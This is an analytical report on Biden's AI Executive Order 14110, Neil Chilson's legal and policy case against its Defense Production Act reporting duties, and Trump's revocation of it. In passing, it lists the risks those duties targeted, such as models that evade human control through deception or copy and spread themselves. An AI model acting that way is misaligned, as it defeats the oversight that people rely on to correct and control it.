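# The Abundance Institute and the Revocation of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

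## What the Biden order required and who the Abundance Institute is

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of a new order, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. The Abundance Institute is a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, had told a House subcommittee ten months before the revocation that Biden's order placed new burdens on AI without authority from Congress.

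An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell departments what to study, buy, publish or propose, and a later president can cancel it just as quickly. To put a duty on a private company, the president needs a power that Congress has already granted. For the duties in Section 4.2 of his order, Biden cited two statutes: the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Chilson's legal case centers on whether the Defense Production Act could support those duties.

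### Instructions to agencies

Most of the Biden order concerned the government itself. It ran to just under 20,000 words. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, the written testimony for that House hearing, Chilson (2024) counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations (about one deliverable in twelve). The policy database AGORA also classes the order as applying mainly to the government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This count is a poor measure of the order's weight, since a single regulation can matter more to a company than many reports.

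Chilson usefully separated the mandates of Section 4.2 from the rest of the order, which he divided into rules for how agencies buy and use AI, requests that agencies apply powers they already had, and calls for guidance and standards.

The instructions on the government's own use of AI bound only the government, though a company selling software to an agency would have to meet the agency's terms. Some of the instructions had little to do with restricting AI. For instance, the secretaries of defense and homeland security had 180 days to complete pilot projects using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. Chilson thought the order was strongest, both legally and as policy, when it dealt with the government's own systems.

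The requests to regulators were more varied. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and at least once a year after that. The health department had to work out how to assess AI tools before they reached the market and monitor them afterwards. Biden could only encourage independent regulators, because the order's definition of "agency" excluded them. The order urged one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, to consider using its rulemaking power over AI. Chilson doubted that encouraging the commission differed much from directing it in practice, because the president nominates the commissioners.

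The last group of requirements directed agencies to write guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail or do harm. It also had to extend its frameworks on AI risk and secure software to cover generative AI. The Treasury had to write a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and the Labor Department had to write best practices for employers.

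None of this guidance bound companies when agencies published it, but some of it could later have become law. For example, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of that, two senior White House officials were to coordinate steps to make some or all of the guidelines mandatory through regulation. If every office had met its deadline, the second period would have ended in late December 2024, four weeks before the revocation. In 2023, some parts of the order bound companies and others bound only the government, but Biden intended some of the voluntary guidance to become binding on companies later.

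### The reporting duties

The order's clearest demands on private firms were the reporting duties in Section 4.2(a). Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose them on two groups.

The first group the order covered was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many settings. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had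 technical safeguards meant to block these uses.

Such a company had to give the government, on an ongoing basis, information about:

- its current and planned training of these models, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team testing based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

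NIST had not yet written its guidance when Biden signed the order. Until it did, the order required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quoted, read Section 4.2 as requiring companies to conduct tests. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text for the stopgap period, which covers only testing "that the company has conducted"; a company that had tested nothing had no results to send. The attorneys general have a stronger case for the period after NIST's guidance, because a duty to report how a model performed in a test seems to imply that somebody had to run the test. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to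 get permission or a license, and it gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release.

The second group was the owners of large computing clusters, the linked machines on which developers train models. This group included individuals and organizations of any kind as well as companies. They had to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. Chilson's testimony misquotes the order's phrase "acquire, develop, or possess" as "acquire, develop, or purchase". This makes the duty look narrower than it was, since someone who had owned a cluster for years also had to report it.

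Computing power decided who was covered. The commerce secretary was to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date, and until then these defaults applied:

| What had to be reported | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | Training that used more than 10^26 operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training that used more than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

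An operation here is a single arithmetic step. A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at full speed, performs 10^20 operations per second. It would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes.

Real training runs fall short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at 40 percent of it the 11.6 days become about 29. A developer could also train a reportable model on a cluster that was not itself reportable. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed could do this in roughly 116 days at full speed. And because the cluster test applied to a single data center, a developer could train a reportable model across several smaller sites, none of which had to be reported.

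Section 4.2 also covered cloud computing companies, under a different legal authority, the emergency powers statute. The commerce secretary was to propose regulations requiring American providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of those services would have had to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities. These duties depended on Commerce completing a regulation, whereas the defaults for developers and cluster owners were already in the order.

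### How far agencies had carried it out

By January 2025 agencies had finished much of the guidance, but they had not issued a final regulation on the reporting duties. The White House budget office issued requirements for agencies' own use of AI in March 2024, and NIST published its generative AI companion to the risk framework that July. Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024.

Work on the reporting requirements moved more slowly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, proposed requiring covered firms to report every quarter. The proposed rule kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations for models and raised the networking speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would cross the thresholds, a very small number for a measure that drew so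 much of the criticism. That number would have grown as computing became cheaper unless Commerce raised the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

Revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already issued. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directs White House officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025).

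### The Abundance Institute

The Abundance Institute was founded after Biden signed the order. Its LinkedIn profile gives 2024 as the founding year, and Chilson was testifying under its name by 21 March, so it must have started early that year. In his testimony, Chilson described it as a "mission-driven nonprofit" that works to create an environment in which emerging technologies can develop and thrive. A preview copy of its website lists aims that include shaping public policy before new technologies become mainstream and shifting the popular narrative "from pessimism to optimism".

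The Abundance Institute's founder and chief executive is Christopher Koopman, a lawyer. He directed the technology policy program at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, before moving to Utah in 2018. There he helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University and served as its executive director before taking his present post, according to his staff page, Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. In University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he said that he and several others had grown tired of observing problems in technology policy and wanted to fix them. That profile puts the institute's staff at 12 and describes a partnership in which the university supplies credibility and access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles. The institute chose AI and energy as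 its first subjects. Koopman said that it speaks for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet", which helps to explain why it would worry about what a rule covering perhaps 15 large firms could mean for later entrants.

Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, came from the same center, where he was a senior research fellow. Before that he worked at Stand Together, the philanthropic network associated with the industrialist Charles Koch, according to his witness biography for a 2025 House hearing, *About Neil* (2025). Earlier, he advised the FTC's acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, and then became the agency's chief technologist. The International Center for Law & Economics profile *Neil Chilson* gives the latter title as acting chief technologist. He therefore knew from experience how a regulator can use voluntary guidance as the standard in an enforcement case, and he warned the subcommittee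 about this.

The institute's funding is harder to trace than its staff's backgrounds. Civic Intelligence's directory *Utah Nonprofit Organizations* names no donors and shows one filing, for 2024, with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. If that was its first year, the institute spent at least $5.5 million of what it took in. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, a profile in a database of links between influential people and organizations, labels the institute "Koch-backed" but gives no figures. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2024 Form 990PF Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) lists grants of $500,000 to the Center for Growth and Opportunity and $2.5 million to Utah State University, but none to the Abundance Institute. The institute could still have received Koch money, because the foundation is only one of several Koch-linked funders and the return covers a single year. The careers of its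 staff clearly connect the institute to the Koch network, and a grant from that network seems likely, but these records do not show one.

The first footnote of Chilson's testimony states that its views are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the views of the Abundance Institute". A year later, Chilson and Smith (2025) used nearly the same words in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, even though the institute's name heads the first page. Josh Smith, the co-author, leads the institute's energy policy work.

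Research organizations routinely use disclaimers like these and often leave their scholars free to disagree with one another. "Not necessarily" is therefore not evidence that the institute disagrees with Chilson. It made him its head of AI policy and sent him to Congress under that title, so it presumably cares what he says there. Still, the arguments against the Biden order are primarily Chilson's, and calling them the institute's position is an inference from his job. That inference is reasonable on the broad question of whether AI needed the order. It is much weaker on finer points, such as how to read a particular section of the Defense Production Act, where Koopman and the rest of the staff may never have taken a view.

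## Chilson's case against the order, 2023 to 2024

Chilson began criticizing the Biden order within a week of its signing, while he still worked at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. On C-SPAN on 6 November 2023, he said it was hard to draw a line "between what is computers and what is AI" and called this a big challenge for the order, according to the center's *Neil Chilson on Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology*. *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI*, a colleague's article for the center, says he identified the reporting duties as the order's one major requirement. Both points were central to his testimony to Congress four and a half months later.

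Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired that hearing on 21 March 2024. The House Oversight Committee titled the hearing and its printed record *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Three of the four witnesses agreed that the White House had overreached: Chilson, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats invited, defended the order. She spoke mostly about civil rights and giving businesses certainty, so no other witness answered Chilson's reading of the Defense Production Act in any detail. The better replies came from outside the hearing, some of them after it.

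### The order's length

Chilson started with the order's size. He used a University of California collection of more than nine thousand executive orders to rank Biden's as the third longest in American history, and calculated that it was 88 times as long as the median. The two longer ones, from 1951 and 1980, set out and then updated the manual for courts-martial. He told the subcommittee that Biden's was therefore the longest regulatory order ever. He also said he had counted 136 deliverables in it.

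These figures are less impressive than they sound. If just under 20,000 words is 88 times the median, the median order is about 225 words long. Most orders that short are presumably routine, and almost any order that tried to set policy would be much longer. The number of deliverables depends on what one counts, and Chilson's colleague at the Center for Growth and Opportunity found 91 directives in the same text. Section 4.2, which Chilson objected to most, is a small part of the order and would have raised the same legal problem if Biden had issued it by itself on two pages.

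Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, said he was puzzled that Chilson minded the order's length, and pointed out that Republican witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order. Chilson replied that the length bothered him because the order "looks like legislation". This is a better point because it concerns the order's breadth, with one president redirecting dozens of agencies on a single subject. In his written testimony, Chilson mentioned a near precedent, a Nixon order on emergency preparedness, but set it aside as a managerial consolidation of earlier orders. But breadth does not make an order unlawful. A president who may issue a hundred instructions separately may also issue them together, so the case against the order has to rest on particular provisions.

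### Does the Act cover only production?

Chilson's main legal claim was that the Defense Production Act exists to get things made. Title I lets the government put its contracts ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, and Title III lets it spend money to expand capacity. Biden was instead demanding confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

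This is correct as a description of Titles I and III, but the government was relying on neither. The order cited the Act only in general terms, and Chilson identified Section 705, in Title VII, as the most relevant provision. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand reports from "any person" whenever he judges that they would help him carry out or enforce the Act. It does not require the person to hold a government contract or the report to increase production. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

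The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, considered the critics' case in its 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memo calls the argument that the Act concerns production and not restriction "legally dubious". LawAI favors regulating advanced AI models, so it is not neutral, but the text of Section 705 supports its view on this point.

Chilson also gave a weak answer on the Act's history. Burchett asked whether presidents had used it to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Chilson said he had heard of a recent request under the Biden order but knew of no earlier one. Yet he wrote in his own testimony that officials most commonly use Section 705 for "industrial base assessments", which are surveys of companies. LawAI cites two by the Commerce Department, one of communications technology supply chains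 that ended in 2022 and one of the AI sector itself in 1994. Chilson may have meant that nobody had used the Act to make a product safer or more limited, a much more defensible claim that he made later in the hearing.

A narrower version of the production argument does have force. Section 705 allows the president to collect information to administer the Act, so the government has to name an activity under the Act that the reports would support. The Biden order named no such activity and referred only to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

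The Bureau of Industry and Security supplied the missing explanation in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) almost six months after Chilson testified. The bureau reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models, in case it had to stimulate their development. It also needed to know how companies tested and protected the models, because an unreliable or easily hacked model makes a weapon dangerous to its owner. Finally, it needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used them.

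The first of these reasons looks like the reason for an ordinary industrial survey, and it would probably have justified asking who was training large models and on what machines. The last is less convincing, because testing whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon reveals a lot about the danger to the public but little about the capacity of defense contractors. Defenders of the order can answer that the Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That may be enough, but it requires a broad reading of the definition.

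Critics wanted a narrow reading of "national defense." Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, accepted that Biden had "plausibly" drawn his authority from Section 705 of the Defense Production Act but argued that the president's concerns lay outside national defense as the Act defines it. The brief's evidence includes the order's language about discrimination, disinformation and displaced workers, which Chilson also quoted. But that language comes from the order's opening section, not from Section 4.2, where the named tests concerned dangers such as biological weapons and software flaws. Those dangers are much closer to national security in the ordinary sense than the labor market is.

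### Does the Act require an emergency?

"The DPA is an emergency power, but there is no emergency here," Chilson wrote. He argued that AI's rapid progress continued a decades-long trend and that the United States already led the field. He added that the order didn't identify the emergency or indicate when it would end. Two analysts from the Americans for Prosperity groups had made a similar case in The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, and Mace repeated it from the chair. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) reported the administration's position that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act.

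The administration did not need to show an emergency, because the president may use Section 705 whenever the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The Act as a whole is not limited to emergencies either. Mehra, who thought Biden had exceeded his authority, quotes its stated aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

A later bill also suggests that the Act does not already require a declared emergency, because the bill would add that requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the proposal, which a House committee approved 41 to 0. It would let presidents use Title I, the power to command priority for government contracts, only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would not add this condition to the power to collect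 information. It would keep that power, forbid using it to obtain sensitive personal data, and raise the maximum fine for refusing to comply from $10,000 to $100,000.

So the emergency argument fails as a reading of the statute. In his spoken statement the same day, Chilson made a different argument: nothing threatened American industry's ability to supply AI, and the White House seemed, if anything, worried about an oversupply. This fits the Act's purposes better, but it would still require too much of the government. The government surveys an industry partly to find out whether it has a problem, and it would learn very little if it had to prove a shortage before asking about one.

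Chilson had a stronger case against how long the duties would last. LawAI, which rejected the emergency argument, agreed that indefinite reporting was unusual, because earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using Section 705 for peacetime surveys of industry, which he thought intruded on business owners. Under the proposed rule published in the Federal Register, a company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

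Mace asked whether the same justification could cover any emerging technology. Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle" and that people would "continue to walk down this road". This was probably his strongest point about the Act. The bureau's reasoning, that the government must know how a product's makers test and secure it because defense firms use it, would also apply to batteries, cloud software and many other products. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, but neither requirement would prevent an inquiry into a whole industry.

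In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further than Biden had, threatening to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, probably under Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, called Biden's reporting duties "far more modest" than this, but thought Biden's precedent made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. This partly supports Chilson's prediction, although Title I would have given Hegseth a basis for the threat even without Biden's order.

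### Could the president act before Congress?

Chilson's remaining legal argument was that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so the president could not use a general reference to the Act to get ahead of it. He said Congress was considering many AI bills (78 in his written testimony, 28 in the transcript of his spoken statement).

This argument adds little to the others. If Section 705 covers the reports, Congress has already authorized them, and unpassed bills do not remove that authority. If it does not cover them, the duties were unlawful whether or not Congress had considered any AI bills.

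Connolly replied with a political argument, that when one branch fails to act on an urgent subject, the others have to. He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, about half of them naming post offices. Turner Lee agreed that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had done nothing. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, answered that a slow Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". Timmons was right about the law. Congress's inaction explains why Biden wanted to act, but it did not give him powers that the Act lacks.

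Critics could have drawn on the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the executive claims vast authority based on ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would have applied awkwardly to the reporting duties, because Section 705 expressly mentions requiring reports and the bureau expected no more than 15 companies to cross its thresholds.

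No court ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert that the law firm Morrison Foerster published soon after the signing, treated the president's authority as an open question. LawAI knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its memo. On the text, the government had the better case for a survey of the industry but a weaker one for permanent reports on safety tests.

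### What the reports might have cost

Members also asked about practical harm. Mace said, wrongly, that companies would have to share their most valuable secrets with the Commerce Department "on a daily basis". The order said "ongoing", and the bureau later proposed quarterly reports. Her worry about security was more serious, because hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before. Asked whether Commerce could keep the data from China, Chilson said, "No, and we should not have to." Section 705 makes it a crime to willfully disclose confidential information collected under it, which may deter officials but not foreign intelligence services.

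Chilson told Timmons that some companies might deliberately stay below the reporting threshold, or move abroad. Morrison Foerster also expected companies to build just under the threshold, as the chipmaker Nvidia had done with export controls. That is plausible for a company near the threshold with little to gain by crossing it, but much less so for the leading developers, who would give up a stronger model to avoid some paperwork.

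Timmons then asked who would go to jail if a company refused to report, and none of the witnesses could tell him. The U.S. Code covers this only in general terms. Any person who willfully fails to do what Section 705 requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Mace asked whether Commerce had started using the Act. Chilson had heard only that some companies received a request in mid-December, and he could not see why, since he understood that no existing model met the threshold. The bureau disclosed in September that it had sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, so the duty was already in operation when the subcommittee met. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC who followed the subject for a living, was relying on hearsay, which supports the critics' complaint that the process was opaque.

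### From a definition to a standard of care

Chilson's policy argument was about the rest of the order, which had a much wider reach. He began with the order's definition of AI, which covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. Chilson thought this included social media feeds, search engines, targeted advertising, insurance models and characters in computer games. He cited the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who believed it likely covered financial software from the 1980s. At the hearing, Chilson added formulas in complicated spreadsheets to his list.

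Biden had borrowed the definition from a 2020 statute that promoted government spending on AI. Chilson argues persuasively that nobody objected then because a software company could ignore that statute without legal consequence. Under the order, dozens of agencies would use the same words to write guidance and rules.

Chilson somewhat overstated the definition's breadth. Its second sentence, which he quoted in full, describes systems that perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to propose options. A spreadsheet formula that somebody typed in does not do this, but a search engine or an insurance model that learns from data plausibly does, so the definition was still very wide. The scope of developers' reporting duties depended instead on the much narrower term "dual-use foundation model". Since Congress wrote the broader definition,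 Biden's use of it is poor evidence that he was usurping Congress.

Next, agencies would write guidance on best practices. It would not be binding, but Chilson thought companies tempted to ignore it would be making a mistake. His example was the FTC, which can act against "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices. Suppose hackers steal a company's customer data, and no regulation specified exactly how to protect it. The FTC compares what the company did with established best practices and, if the company fell short, may conclude that it acted unfairly. The company can then face large costs and binding restrictions on how it operates. If it claimed to follow a standard and did not, it may also face a deception case. Chilson expected the AI guidance to work the same way. He added that courts hearing negligence suits could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care, the level of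 caution the law expects of a reasonable company.

LawAI, an advocate of oversight, described almost the same mechanism as an opportunity. If courts accepted that releasing a model without following safety best practices was unfair or deceptive, the FTC could reach settlements like those in its data-security cases, with outside audits and even the deletion of models. LawAI thought this could come to resemble a licensing regime, one case at a time. The mechanism is probably real, since LawAI and Chilson agreed on how guidance could become binding even though Chilson opposed the order. LawAI saw little sign, though, that the FTC wanted to regulate AI this way.

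This is less clearly a reason to object. Chilson's preferred system relies on general laws against fraud and unfair practices, negligence suits, and technical standards from professional bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association. In that system too, a judge or regulator has to decide what a careful company would have done, and will look for a standard somewhere. Chilson's real disagreement was over who should write that standard. Turner Lee thought government guidance would give companies "improved certainty and baselines". She may well be right about large companies with lawyers, but a small company that has never heard of the guidance could first learn about it in a lawsuit.

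Chilson was also concerned about open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use and change. He said it was unclear how the order applied to them and warned that they could struggle to comply with new rules. He cited an open letter from the investor Marc Andreessen and others, who saw the order as a threat to open-source competition with proprietary systems. He did not say which requirement would cause the trouble. The most likely one is the duty to report who possessed a model's weights and how the company guarded them, which makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. At the order's thresholds, that problem would have affected only the very largest open models.

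### What Chilson accepted and what he asked for

Chilson accepted parts of the order. He agreed that the president could gather information, urge agencies to apply powers they already had, and direct the government's own use of AI, for instance in criminal justice. He called some of these actions advisable, and complained that Biden had done too little to protect civil liberties from government misuse of AI. He also told Burchett that AI raised national security concerns, especially over China, though not the kind that the Defense Production Act addresses.

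Chilson closed his testimony by asking for continued congressional oversight, democratic accountability and "potentially legislative or judicial course correction". He did not call for outright repeal there or in his answers at the hearing. A court that accepted his whole argument about the Defense Production Act would have struck down the reporting duties in Section 4.2(a) and left the rest of the order in place, including all the guidance he warned about. Trump's promise to repeal the order went well beyond what Chilson asked of Congress that day.

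## The revocation of January 2025 and how each side received it

Trump promised to cancel the Biden order before Chilson testified against it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would do so on his first day back in office and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (Lovelace, 2024). Chilson instead argued mainly that Biden lacked authority from Congress. The Abundance Institute probably did not exist when Trump first made the promise, so it is unlikely to have inspired it.

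Trump revoked Biden's AI order on Monday, 20 January 2025, as he had promised, within hours of returning to the White House. He did so through Executive Order 14148 (90 Fed. Reg. 8237), which lists 78 revoked actions, lettered (a) to (zzz), the same total he gave in a later order. The Biden order is the 59th item, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section justifies the revocations by citing diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and does not mention AI.

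Executive Order 14179 followed on Thursday. Trump wrote in its first section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", which may be why EPIC (2025), a privacy and civil-rights organization, credited it with overturning the Biden order, though Trump had already revoked that order. *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025) required three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, and grant exemptions wherever that took time. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

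Trump named only two documents for revision, both budget office memos on the government's own use and purchase of AI. He did not identify any rule that had hindered a company. He also kept the statutory definition of AI that Biden had used, which Chilson thought was broad enough to include computer game characters, though the definition matters less in an order that places no duties on companies.

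### What ended and what survived

The reporting duties ended at once, although accounts differ on how far they had taken effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, announced in MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* that developers of the most advanced models no longer had to share safety test results with the government. ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, by David Robusto, called the requirements "theoretical" because Commerce had never finished its rule. Each account was partly right, since Commerce had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 but had only proposed the quarterly reports. A general freeze on new regulations, which Trump also ordered on 20 January, halted that proposal and the one for cloud companies.

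The public knows little about how the confidential exchanges between companies and the government worked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). This makes the loss hard to measure, because outsiders cannot tell whether the reports contained anything that companies were not already volunteering.

Most of the order's other work was finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told reporters that its work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise judged that the repeal itself had little substantive impact. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models and developed best practices, survived because Commerce had created it under powers that predated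 the order. A pilot program that gave researchers computing power and data also survived, though Robusto thought it might stop taking new projects.

The revocation ended the duties Chilson considered unlawful, but it did not resolve his wider worry that regulators and courts would turn voluntary guidance into a standard of care. That guidance remained in place, so judges could still consult NIST's document on generative AI.

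The two memos Trump singled out also came from the part of the Biden order that Chilson liked best, which covered the government's own systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the administration to weaken the memos' restrictions on AI that affects people's rights or safety. At a House hearing on 1 April, published as the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Florida Democrat Maxwell Frost complained that Trump had already reversed testing requirements meant to protect civil rights and liberties. Chilson had criticized Biden in 2024 for doing too little to protect civil liberties from government AI, so by his own standards that reversal was a drawback of the revocation.

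### The institute's reaction

No statement by Koopman or Chilson from the week of the revocation is readily available, though either may have commented on social media. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Americans for Prosperity welcomed the end of a "classic case of government overreach" and the preservation of limits on presidential emergency powers. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation called Trump's actions "a good start" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" in *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess*.

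Chilson's view of the revocation has to come from documents written before and after it. Before the revocation, he spoke to the reporter Nicastro (2025) for the magazine article *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?*. He saw the reporting duties as typical of Biden's emphasis on risk and celebrated the appointment of investor David Sacks as Trump's AI adviser. In March, Chilson and Smith supported the policy goal of Executive Order 14179.

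On 2 April Chilson told a House subcommittee on antitrust that the Trump administration had moved the federal conversation about AI from fear to opportunity. "This is a welcome change," he said, according to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He added in his written testimony that Trump had promptly "swept away" the Biden order. Chilson approved of the new direction but did not directly judge the revocation in that testimony. At the same hearing, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, called the revocation "generally a very positive step". Chilson noted in a standard footnote to his written testimony that the views were his own, and none of these documents includes a statement from Koopman.

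### Did the Biden order favor the biggest firms?

In his April 2025 written testimony, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) also argued that the Biden order had put American AI on a path to less innovation and less competition, to the benefit of the largest companies. He had barely developed this argument a year earlier.

The argument starts from the health of the market. Eleven developers produced models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. One industry map showed 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year's edition. The largest cloud provider's market share had slipped from 33 to 30 percent. Chilson saw overregulation as the main threat to that market. He relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use political influence to obtain rules that keep rivals out. Even without such lobbying, large firms can absorb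 the cost of complying with a rule more easily than small ones. In Chilson's account, Biden had tried to draw the biggest AI companies into "a soft standard-setting cabal" that would have disadvantaged smaller companies and future challengers.

The point about compliance costs does not fit the reporting duties, because the threshold of 10^26 operations left out all but a few developers. A startup building on somebody else's model had nothing to report. Chilson's own count of GPT-4-level developers comes from a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold. A newcomer could have matched GPT-4's scale, then used several times as much computing power before its model reached the threshold. If the duties affected competition at all, they put the leaders at a slight disadvantage.

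Chilson's charge is more plausible when applied to the guidance. If a few large companies help write best practices that courts later enforce, a firm with ten employees has to meet a standard designed for a firm with a compliance department. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a similar warning about "regulatory capture" in *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025).

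Some evidence that Chilson did not use supports this. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made public commitments to the Biden administration before the order. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon later joined a coalition asking Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law. Large companies were evidently comfortable with a federal body that develops best practices, as Stigler's theory would predict. But universities and nonprofits joined the same coalition, and a company might simply want a competent agency to deal with.

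The evidence Chilson did cite is thin. His only footnote for the "cabal" claim cites a TechCrunch story about the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he was "very scared" after meeting Biden officials. Andreessen was a prominent critic of the order and sat on Meta's board. His account of a private meeting cannot show what the order would have done to small firms.

In the next paragraph, Chilson also complained that Biden's antitrust agencies were too suspicious of the industry, citing an FTC inquiry that compelled Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to disclose their AI investments and alliances. An administration can favor firms through one agency and investigate them through another, but such an inquiry would be odd for a government trying to protect those firms from competition.

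Chilson's figures also do not show competition declining under the order. Most come from 2024, when the order was in force all year, and they include record fundraising of more than $97 billion by American AI startups. Chilson could answer that the damage lay ahead, because guidance takes years to reach the courts and Commerce never finished its rule. That is a fair reply, but it makes his claim a forecast that nobody can check now that the order has been revoked.

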